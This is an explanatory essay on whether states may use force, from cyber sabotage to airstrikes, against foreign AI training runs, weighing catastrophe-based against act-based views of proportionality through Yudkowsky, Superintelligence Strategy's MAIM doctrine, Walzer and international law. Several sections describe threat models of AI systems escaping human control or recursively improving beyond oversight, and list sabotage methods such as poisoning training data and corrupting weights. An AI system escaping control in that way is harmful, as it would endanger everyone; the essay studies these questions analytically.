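# Force against AI training runs: judging proportionality by the expected catastrophe or by the act of computing

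## The question and the terms it turns on

The use of force against AI training runs is a problem in the ethics and law of war. The question is whether one state may attack computing facilities in another to stop people there from building an AI system that nobody could control. Policy papers already discuss the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid the largest training runs, put pressure on states that refuse to comply, and disrupt their projects "if needed". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states improve their ability to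 cripple one another's AI projects with cyberattacks, to avoid "kinetic" (physical) attacks such as airstrikes.

People who write about using force against AI training runs disagree mainly about what to weigh that force against. Holders of the catastrophe-based view weigh it against the disaster it would make less likely, while holders of the act-based view look to what the other state has done or is visibly about to do. Other writers take a position between these two and would permit force before any attack, but only under conditions fixed in advance.

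### An airstrike on a data centre

In a hypothetical case, a company in State B is training a very large AI model in a civilian data centre. The training breaks no law of State B and no treaty that State B has signed, and neither the company nor State B's government means anyone harm. About forty people are in the building at any hour. The government of State A believes that the finished system might escape human control, and it is considering an airstrike that would destroy the building and the chips inside.

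State A's critics can describe the strike as an attack on technicians who are doing lawful computing and have neither hurt nor threatened anybody. On this description, the strike only stops a company from finishing a product, which doesn't justify one death, let alone forty. Even a raid on an empty building, timed to wreck only the cooling plant, looks like the destruction of a foreign company's property for no good reason.

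State A's defenders can say that the same strike interrupts a danger to everyone, including the citizens of State B. Suppose State A's analysts estimate a one-in-a-million chance that this run will kill all eight billion people now alive. The expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is then 8,000 deaths, two hundred times the toll of the strike. At one chance in a thousand, it is eight million deaths, and by the same reasoning State A could fight a large war to stop the run. These figures are made up, and they assume that the strike would remove the danger completely. But even if they changed a good deal, a tiny probability of everyone's death would still outweigh almost any use of force.

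Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. They describe the same building and the same forty people in it, but nearly any force would be excessive under one and acceptable under the other.

### What State A fears

A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces an AI model on a large cluster of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Their draft treaty prohibits runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. By their figures, the Chinese model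 DeepSeek-R1, which was already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about four times the limit. A run can therefore be routine commercial work and also belong to a class that some experts want to ban as a danger to humanity.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a superintelligent system as more capable than large organisations of people. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human interests in a way that people can no longer stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly, and reports wide disagreement among experts. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never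 acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

State A might also have the more familiar fear that State B will become too powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish this from the fear of losing control of AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war are old dangers of arms races, while losing control of the technology is a new one that could endanger the survival of every country, including the winner of the race. In the case above, State A sincerely fears loss of control. This makes its position more sympathetic than that of a state protecting its lead, but also more unusual by the standards of military ethics, because no human intends the harm it fears.

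### When a state may resort to force

*Jus ad bellum* is the set of moral and legal rules on when a state may resort to force, while *jus in bello* governs how states fight once at war. The central condition of *jus ad bellum* is just cause, the kind of wrong or danger that can justify resorting to force at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, lists two traditional just causes: defence of one's own state or an ally, and intervention to avert the very gravest crimes against a population. The UN Charter's rules on force are also narrow. Neither source lists training an AI model as a ground for force, so State A has to argue either that the danger falls under an existing ground or that a new one is needed.

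Last resort is the condition that no less harmful measure would avert the danger. It does not require every conceivable alternative to have failed, because a government can always try more diplomacy. State A has many less harmful measures to consider before an airstrike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention spying on developers, poisoning the training data, corrupting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and undermining the cooling or power supply. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which would help to hide many of these attacks. Lazar's test is comparative. If an alternative would do less harm but is also less likely to work, the question is whether the reduction in expected harm is large enough that the state must accept the extra risk. Sabotage that killed nobody and had nearly as good a chance of halting the run would rule out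 the airstrike.

Preemption is using force first against an imminent attack, one so close that there is no time for anything but force. Prevention is using force first against a danger that may arise later but is not imminent. Lawyers have long stated the condition of imminence in the words of the nineteenth-century Caroline formula. In *Just War Theory*, a survey of the field, Lazar cites Israel's opening attack in the Six Day War of 1967 as an example of preemption that the political theorist Michael Walzer defended. Lazar explains that prevention is harder to defend because the more distant a threat is, the more likely it is that something short of fighting will deal with it. A strike on State B's data centre is closer to prevention, but the term fits awkwardly because theorists developed both concepts for enemies who might one day attack, and State B has no plan to attack.

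Proportionality has two meanings in this field, which people often confuse. Proportionality of resort requires that the harm done by going to war not be excessive compared with the good that can justify it. Proportionality in a single attack applies once a war is under way. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states it as a ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

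The two conditions call for different comparisons, as Lazar points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Judging a resort to war means comparing it with not fighting, whereas judging a single attack means comparing it with continuing the war without that attack. If States A and B were already at war and State B's army relied on the data centre, an officer in State A's air force would weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military value of the target. The officer would not have to judge whether the war should have started. In the actual case the two states are at peace, so there is no war effort for the strike to assist. State A's cabinet has to justify starting a war, even if it hopes the war will consist of a single night's bombing.

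### Which goods and harms count

To judge whether a war would be excessive, a cabinet must first know which goods and harms to count. In *Morality and Contemporary Warfare*, the ethicist James Turner Johnson comes close to counting all of them, holding that the overall good a war achieves must be greater than the harm it does. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that some goods should not count. In his example, a nation with a just cause for war is also in a recession, and fighting would lift its economy and the world's out of the slump, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka accepts that the economic gain would be real but argues that it cannot help make the war proportionate, because merely economic goods do not justify killing. He says the same of a war that would speed up scientific research, or satisfy soldiers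 who are tired of training and want real combat.

Hurka counts in a war's favour only the goods contained in its just cause and a few others tied to it. A sufficient just cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify war by itself. A contributing just cause becomes a legitimate aim and adds weight only once a sufficient one exists. His main example of a contributing cause is disarmament. A country's ownership of weapons it may someday use for aggression is not a sufficient reason to attack it, so on this view Israel was wrong to bomb Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming Iraq became a legitimate aim for the coalition that drove it out. Hurka compares this with criminal punishment. A court may not imprison someone for being likely to commit a crime, but when it sentences someone who has committed one, it may consider how to prevent the next.

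In a second essay, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka states that "merely preventive war is wrong" and adds a test for other kinds of goods. They count in favour of war only if they come from achieving the just cause, rather than from the means to it. If Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and used their oil to drive up the world price, Hurka thinks preventing that economic harm would have counted in favour of war, because it would have come from ending the occupation, which was the just cause. A boom that ends a recession does not count if it comes from spending on arms, because that spending is only a means to the just cause.

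No similar limit applies to harms. If a war will damage the economy, hold back research or cause pain to soldiers who would rather not fight, those harms count against it. Hurka excludes very few harms, such as the sadness of an aggressor's citizens at their defeat. He gives less weight to the deaths of soldiers who volunteered, because he thinks they accepted the risk of being killed in war. The technicians in State B accepted no such risk, so their deaths count in full. State A must also count the losses of every business and hospital that depends on the data centre, and above all the chance that State B hits back. Hurka's example is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. It gave NATO a just cause for war, but most people think it would have been terribly wrong to resist by force because of the risk of nuclear war. Hurka doesn't think NATO could have escaped that conclusion by blaming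 the Soviet Union for any escalation.

Hurka limits which kinds of goods count, but not how remote they may be in time or in the chain of causes. He writes that if a war really would end all war forever, that would count massively in its favour. A catastrophe years away could therefore count very heavily in State A's favour if preventing it qualified as a just cause.

Some philosophers doubt that the restriction on which goods count is quite as strict as Hurka makes it. Lazar thinks that economic benefits probably never rescue a disproportionate war in practice, but he hesitates to exclude them in principle because economic progress also saves lives. In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, Jeff McMahan (2014) retracted his own argument for exclusion, which was that a good that cannot justify a war by itself cannot sensibly be part of the justification for one. His counterexample is a government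 that censors the press, rigs elections and forces people into jobs. Each of these wrongs might be too minor to justify killing the officials responsible, but together they might be grave enough. On McMahan's corrected view, more can count as a just cause, but each element must still help to prevent or put right a *wrong*.

The two descriptions of State B's data centre differ on whether that requirement is met. Hurka considers a country that harms the world economy by shutting off its own oil exports, as it has a legal right to do. He says that preventing that harm is neither a sufficient nor a contributing just cause. Someone who holds the act-based view can argue that State B is likewise exercising its legal rights by carrying out the training run, so the eight billion lives don't count in the proportionality judgment and there is no benefit to weigh against the forty deaths.

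A defender of the catastrophe-based view will answer that expensive oil is a poor comparison for human extinction. Hurka's account leaves room for this reply, because he finds no single feature that the just causes share and calls them "just the items on a list". If no deeper principle underlies the list, an argument for adding an item needs to show only that the new danger is as grave as the old ones, and extinction is graver than any of them. But most of the items on the list are wrongs that somebody commits, and an accident is not a wrong just because it is grave.

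McMahan argues that there is a just cause only when the people it is necessary to attack are potentially liable, meaning they bear enough responsibility for a threat of unjustified harm to lose their right not to be attacked. If the technicians in State B do not meet that standard, State A has no just cause in his sense. It might still claim a lesser-evil justification, which allows harming people who keep all their rights, provided the alternative is far worse. McMahan accepts that a war could be morally justified in this way without being just.

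The disagreement over State B's data centre is therefore first about just cause and only then about amounts of harm. Two advisers to State A's cabinet could agree that the strike will kill forty people and that the training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and still give opposite advice because one thinks the second figure should be left out of the calculation.

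## The case for measuring force against the catastrophe it would prevent

An adviser who tells State A's cabinet to count the one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction holds the catastrophe-based view. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. American strategists have since discussed similar attacks, partly for other reasons. None of these writers sets the argument out in steps, but in its strongest form it has five premises:

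1. The training run carries a real chance of producing an AI system that nobody can control.
2. The harm from such a system would fall on everyone, including the attacking state and the state that trained it.
3. No defence would work once the system had escaped control.
4. Force against the run therefore answers that danger, and a state should weigh it against the danger and not against the act of computing.
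5. A limited strike with conventional weapons does little harm by comparison.

If all five are true, the strike on State B's data centre can be proportionate even though the people it kills have attacked nobody.

### How the premises fit together

The first premise needs only a real chance of losing control. Yudkowsky goes further and believes that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* ties the danger to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine ten thousand copies of an artificial researcher that works a hundred times faster than a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. People could not test the later stages on a large scale without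 risking disaster. The three think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control.

State A would therefore need to know what State B's run is for. A run that produces another commercial chatbot supports the first premise much less than one that produces the AI researchers for a recursion, even if both use the same number of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes two ways of losing control that an airstrike on a training run might not prevent. People could hand so many decisions to AI that their economies and armies no longer worked without it, and no single building would be responsible. Or somebody could deliberately release a dangerous system after its training had finished.

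The second premise separates this case from most wars. A state that plans an invasion expects to gain at its victim's expense, but if State B's system escapes control, State B and its own technicians will suffer along with everyone else. State A can therefore present the strike as protection for State B's population, although that population never asked for it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that even allies of a state that began a recursion would have reason to be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

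The third premise is why State A can't wait until it is attacked. A country can usually fight back after an invasion, and nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack. Neither would work if people were to the AI what three-year-olds are to an adult, a comparison made in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Yudkowsky similarly argues that engineers normally improve a technology by studying its failures, but nobody would survive this one to study it.

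Acting early does not remove the danger, however, because after the strike State B would still have its researchers and could buy new chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that even a lasting threat of sabotage would only postpone superintelligence. State A may count only the share of the risk that the strike removes, which might be small if several other companies are close behind. A delay is worth more if everyone else has stopped too, which is one reason for holders of the catastrophe-based view to want a worldwide ban and not just a single raid.

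The moral argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The first three are claims about what might happen, and a reader could accept them all and still hold, as Hurka's account allows, that harm from a lawful activity doesn't belong in the calculation. A defender can reply with a different example, in which a laboratory in State B has every permit it needs to work on a virus that could start a deadly pandemic. If neighbouring states feared a leak, it would be odd to tell them to judge their precautions by how peaceful the laboratory work looked. The example makes it plausible that outsiders may take account of a danger that nobody intends, but it doesn't settle whether they may kill the laboratory's staff. To justify killing them, a defender has to rely on the size of the disaster.

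On the fifth premise, the harm a strike does depends partly on its target. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. This limits the deaths the bombs cause, but it has no effect on whether State B hits back, and the harm stays small only if State B chooses not to.

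### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky's essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, appeared in March 2023, shortly after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought six months was far too short, since making superhuman AI safe might take thirty years or more. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large computing clusters and track all the specialised chips that companies sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

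In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that if a country outside the agreement is building a computing cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wants diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Nuclear-armed allies, he writes, should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

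The country in the first passage never joined the agreement, so, like State B in the hypothetical case, it would have broken no promise. The word "rogue" is easy to misread here because it suggests a country that has broken its word, or perhaps a criminal group.

Some readers took the second passage as a proposal to use nuclear weapons against countries that kept training AI. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in notes he added to the essay within days. He meant conventional strikes, and he accepted the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using them first. He wanted governments that would bomb a data centre despite a threat of nuclear retaliation to say so in advance, because the country building it might otherwise count on them to back down. He blamed unclear commitments of this kind for the outbreak of both world wars.

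The ban would apply to everyone, which matters for the second premise. In the essay, China must be able to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage, and China could hardly believe this while American companies or the American military kept training large models. Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated the agreement at all.

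An early objection was that the essay amounted to a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that every law ultimately rests on force, because the police will use it against lawbreakers who resist arrest. He argued that anyone who proposes a law or treaty should admit this, so that opponents can object that the law or treaty does not justify the force. He distinguished the force he was proposing, used by states under rules that everybody could read beforehand, from individuals taking up arms against people whose work they consider harmful.

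This reply is a good answer to anyone who took the essay as encouragement to attack AI researchers, but it helps State A less. The police may arrest a thief because the law against theft applies to the thief, whereas a treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a country that had not signed. He mentioned as a precedent Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, which Hurka's theory condemns. The reply therefore leaves open whether force against a state that has not signed would be lawful or just.

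*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the proposal but adds steps before the attack. In its scenario the leading powers have agreed to stop, but another nuclear-armed country considers the danger imaginary and starts work on a data centre. The allies tell it that they are afraid for their lives and ask it not to build. They warn that if it continues, they will destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional strike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. They also offer it a place in the treaty with the same rights and duties as every other member. The tone is more conciliatory than in *Time*, but the commitment to use force is the same. Article XII of the institute's draft treaty puts the idea in legal form.

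Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest a very low threshold for international monitoring, around eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Hardly any site of that size could produce a superintelligence by itself, and its computations would probably be harmless. An attack on one would therefore protect the ban, and anyone defending the attack would have to weigh the deaths against the danger of the ban collapsing. The fourth premise is much easier to accept for a giant cluster in the middle of recursive self-improvement.

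### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* envisages some of the same attacks without calling for a permanent ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that no great power will stand by while a rival builds an AI strong enough to dominate it. Each will threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position because data centres are hard to defend. Burying one deep underground would add years to its construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

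They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to wider hostilities that might threaten things unconnected with AI. They consider physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary". They also want rival governments to discuss the ladder beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war.

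Forecasting that states will attack one another's AI projects does not justify those attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to arguing that they can be justified. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had criticised the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals are defending themselves. They write that the threat of sabotage "can be a proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power, and that such a bid could count as an act of war. That defends only the threat, but elsewhere they think disruption itself would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

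They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect opinion to change as security officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the officials, but a prediction that governments will one day accept such attacks is weak evidence that the attacks are just, because governments have come to accept bad practices before.

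Other critics doubt that MAIM would work. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest threats for a recursion. Critics also charge that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates this danger with or without MAIM. They warn that without agreed procedures, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war.

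These replies make a stronger case for rules to manage sabotage than for any particular act of sabotage. Two governments might be wise to agree on a ladder of escalation, but one of them might still do wrong by taking a step on it that kills people.

### Planning for a Chinese lead

The American debate became more specific with *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the first and third premises are less secure at the point where the report's scenarios begin.

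Press coverage concentrated on military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Wilkins also quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating its facilities or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he is much more worried about bombing. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

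The formal recommendation is also more modest than the headlines. CNAS advises the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Participants could conclude that bombing would be a terrible idea. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards it.

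Several of the report's caveats weaken the case for an early attack. CNAS makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. It supposes that AGI arrives in order to think through the consequences, although Wilkins describes the report as assuming that AGI is inevitable. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. He adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight. American officials could not then be sure that China was close to AGI, and they would have to decide on a strike without knowing whether it was months too early or already too late.

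The reaction in China gives some reason to doubt that a strike would be small. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief in China's state media, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't speak for the government, and such threats are easy to make. Still, American planners could not assume that China would treat the destruction of its most valuable computers as a limited event just because the United States called it one.

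### Losing control and losing to a rival

These texts often merge two dangers that Rendall and colleagues keep separate: losing control of AI and being overtaken by a rival that controls it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's survival is at risk whether its rival loses or keeps control of a powerful AI. This may be a fair account of how a frightened government would think, but as a justification for killing people it conflates two quite different cases.

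Suppose that State B's system works as its makers intend. State B's economy pulls ahead, and its military acquires weapons that State A cannot match. State A has lost a great deal and may be at State B's mercy, but State B has won, so the second premise, that everyone loses, is false. If State A bombs the data centre in this case, it takes an advantage away from State B for its own benefit. It can't tell the families of the forty dead that the raid protected them too, because it could say that only if it had feared that State B would lose control of the system.

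A defender might object that the people of State B could suffer under their own victorious government. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But that danger depends on who governs State B, and it does not threaten the rulers. An uncontrollable AI would endanger both the rulers and their subjects under any kind of government.

The third premise is also weaker when the danger is dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole access to superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals and might even escape nuclear deterrence. CNAS is more sceptical about AGI, because whoever had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Rivals would then have time to catch up or bargain. Governments have reversed many military disadvantages, but nobody knows how to recover from losing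 control of a superintelligence.

Unlike an accident, a bid for dominance gives State A an adversary. If State B's leaders intend to subdue other countries, they are planning the kind of wrong that has traditionally been a just cause for war. The claim that a bid for superintelligence can be an act of war depends on this intention. Someone who argues from both dangers can combine the hostile intention behind dominance with the universal disaster of an accident, and so make the case for force appear stronger than the facts of either danger allow.

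A rival's AI project can threaten both State A's influence and human control of AI, since a government desperate to win may knowingly accept a high risk of losing control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a risk above ten per cent if the alternative were to fall behind. Such leaders would be risking everyone's lives for their own country's benefit, and State A would have a better case against them than against an innocent company. Even then, State A should count the deaths that would follow from a loss of control as part of the catastrophe, but not its own lost influence.

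Writers on deterrence mostly start from the fear that a rival will dominate. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. But a loss of control would be just as deadly if several states had built the system together. Mark Beall, a former US defence official, separates the two problems more sharply in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. He describes one race against China for economic and military supremacy and another between humanity and its own creations, and warns that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". He thinks the prospect of a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage may tempt states into preemptive war, and in the same talk he condemns talk of bombing data centres as irresponsible. The news outlet 三立新聞網 conflates the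 two problems when it presents Stokes's proposals as a guard against the technology getting out of control, although the scenario it describes is one in which China develops AGI first.

How a government treats its own AI projects is useful evidence of which danger it fears. Yudkowsky's moratorium would stop American training runs along with Chinese ones. CNAS instead advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense for a government that fears falling behind, but one that believed the Chinese system was uncontrollable would have little use for a copy, except perhaps to study it under very tight security.

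The same test applies to State A. If it bombs State B's data centre and then carries on with its own comparable run, it has removed little of the danger to humanity, unless it has good reason to think its own methods are much safer. It may have protected its lead, but it cannot then count the eight billion lives as a benefit of the strike.

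## The case for measuring force against what the other state has done

If State A shut down its own large training runs before attacking State B's, it could answer the charge that it is only protecting its lead. Someone who holds the act-based view would still oppose the strike, even if they shared all of State A's fears about superintelligence and wanted a worldwide ban. State B has attacked nobody and is not preparing to, so on this view State A has no attack to weigh its force against and no right to kill the forty people in the building.

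### Walzer's argument against preventive war

The moral argument for this position is much older than the debate about AI. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), used it against wars fought to stop a rival state from growing too strong. One of his examples is the War of the Spanish Succession, which England and its allies fought in the early eighteenth century to keep France and Spain from uniting under one royal family. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Walzer finds two assumptions behind such wars: that a balance of power preserves liberty, and that fighting before the balance has tipped too far brings smaller losses than fighting afterwards.

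Walzer objects to such a war because of the people it kills. Soldiers massed on a border, ready to fight, are already instruments of a plan to attack. Other soldiers might become a danger one day, but until then they are doing nothing wrong. Making war on them, he writes, will "always be a charge against us". He therefore rejects any attack that does not "wait upon and respond to the willful acts of an adversary". The objection is stronger for State B's technicians, who are civilians, than for soldiers, who at least train to fight.

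A rule that requires an adversary to act first can still permit force before the adversary attacks. Walzer thinks the Caroline formula is too strict, and he would let a state strike first once it faces a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. Such a threat has three parts: the adversary clearly intends to do injury, it is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk. Walzer requires evidence from the present, whereas the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel had accepted weaker evidence, such as a rival's past greed, its growing power or its refusal to give guarantees.

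Walzer works this out through the Six Day War. In May 1967, Egypt moved a large army into the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war. But it could keep its professional soldiers on the border indefinitely, whereas Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so every week of diplomacy left Israel more exposed. Israel struck on 5 June, and Walzer considers this a clear case of legitimate anticipation. He stresses that Israel's fear alone would not have justified the strike, but Israel was really in danger and Nasser had intended to put it there.

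### Applying the test to State B

State B has no intent to injure anyone. Part of Walzer's evidence against Nasser is that the Egyptian troop movements served no more limited goal. The company in State B obviously has such a goal, since it wants to finish its model and sell it. State A might infer hostility if State B refuses to stop after repeated warnings, but the refusal could show that State B's government is reckless or does not believe the warnings, and neither amounts to wanting to hurt people.

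Active preparation is harder to judge. State B is in one sense actively preparing, since the chips in its data centre run day and night. But Walzer means preparation that makes a hostile intent dangerous, and State B has no such intent. He adds that even the military build-up of an ordinary arms race is no threat "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". If State B had joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted and then secretly trained a model above the limit, State A could point to a broken promise. It might even claim that State B had broken a tacit limit if all the leading powers had stayed below a certain size for years, each relying on the others to do the same. In the case as described, State B has not agreed to any limit, formally or tacitly.

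State A's case is strongest on the danger of waiting. Once training ends, the company can copy the finished model to other sites, and bombing the original building will achieve little. If the system might escape control before anyone notices, State A may not have even that long. Israel's mobilization of its reservists limited the time for diplomacy in 1967, and the end of the training run could do the same here. Force would still have to be a last resort, as Walzer also holds.

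Walzer requires all three parts of the test, so meeting one is not enough. The result would be different if State B were seeking dominance. Suppose its leaders announced that they would use the finished system to disarm their neighbours, and military engineers moved into the data centre to connect the model to weapons. State A could point to an intent to injure and to preparations that made that intent dangerous.

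The test therefore makes force easier to justify against a planned conquest than against an accident that would kill everyone. On the catastrophe-based view, force is easier to justify against the accident, because extinction is worse than conquest. Walzer's ranking makes sense only if the rules exist mainly to settle what people may do to one another, and only secondarily to prevent the largest possible loss.

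### People who have attacked nobody

That purpose comes from a claim about individual rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar explains that for Walzer, everyone has rights to life and liberty. War takes these from people, which is permissible only if they have lost their rights "through some act" of their own. Philosophers disagree about which acts are enough, and the question is harder when nobody intends the danger. But on Walzer's account, State A has to justify force against the technicians by something they did, rather than by the size of the disaster it fears.

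State A could reply that its target is the chips and that the deaths would be a side effect. Traditional just war theory permits some unintended killing of civilians, but only in attacks on military objectives, and a company's data centre is not one just because it contains valuable computers. State A could also warn the staff to leave, as the US Navy did in 1988 before it shelled Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. A warning might save all forty lives, which would remove the gravest objection to the raid. Walzer would still think State A had wronged State B, because he bases a state's claim to its territory on its citizens' rights, including their right to a common life they have made for themselves.

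The other moral reason for waiting is that people who might do harm later can still decide against it. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that the only just cause for war was a wrong already received. *Risking aggression*, a modern paper on preventive war, defends a similar position, arguing that attacking a country for crimes it has not committed violates the rights that just war theory exists to defend. States must therefore accept some danger, which the paper calls "the price for global peace". In State B's case, the company might run out of money, its engineers might see alarming behaviour and stop, or the government might sign a treaty, but an airstrike treats State B as though it had already chosen the worst outcome.

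This reason is more convincing for armies than for training runs. A general has to order an invasion, and there may still be peace until the order goes out, but a loss of control requires no such order. The people in State B might never choose to do harm, and they might lose the power to stop the system without realising it. But during training they can switch the machines off, and State A can try to persuade them to.

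### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 51 preserves their "inherent right" of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council can also authorise force. An airstrike on State B is plainly a use of force, so unless the Council has authorised it, State A has to claim self-defence, which first requires an armed attack.

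The leading judgment on what counts as an armed attack is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports and oil installations, and armed the rebels known as the contras. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was supplying an insurgency. The Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, such as an invasion by regular troops, or a raid of similar scale by armed bands that a state has sent across the border. Sending weapons to another country's rebels did not qualify. If arming people who are already fighting a neighbouring government is not an armed attack, it is very hard to see how training an AI model at home could be one.

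The Court added that, without an armed attack, the American operations would have been unlawful even if they had been necessary and proportionate. State A therefore cannot make its strike lawful by keeping it small. The judgment also addresses a complaint like State A's. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and took it as proof of aggressive intent. The Court replied that only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments. Commercial computing is presumably no more restricted than weapons. A defender of the catastrophe-based view could fairly object that the judges had in mind weapons that stay under their owner's control.

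The law allows one state to defend another, but only if the victim itself declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. The Court noted that El Salvador first did this publicly in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. State A would not meet this requirement by claiming to act for everyone, including the people of State B, because State B has not asked for help and humanity has no government to ask on its behalf.

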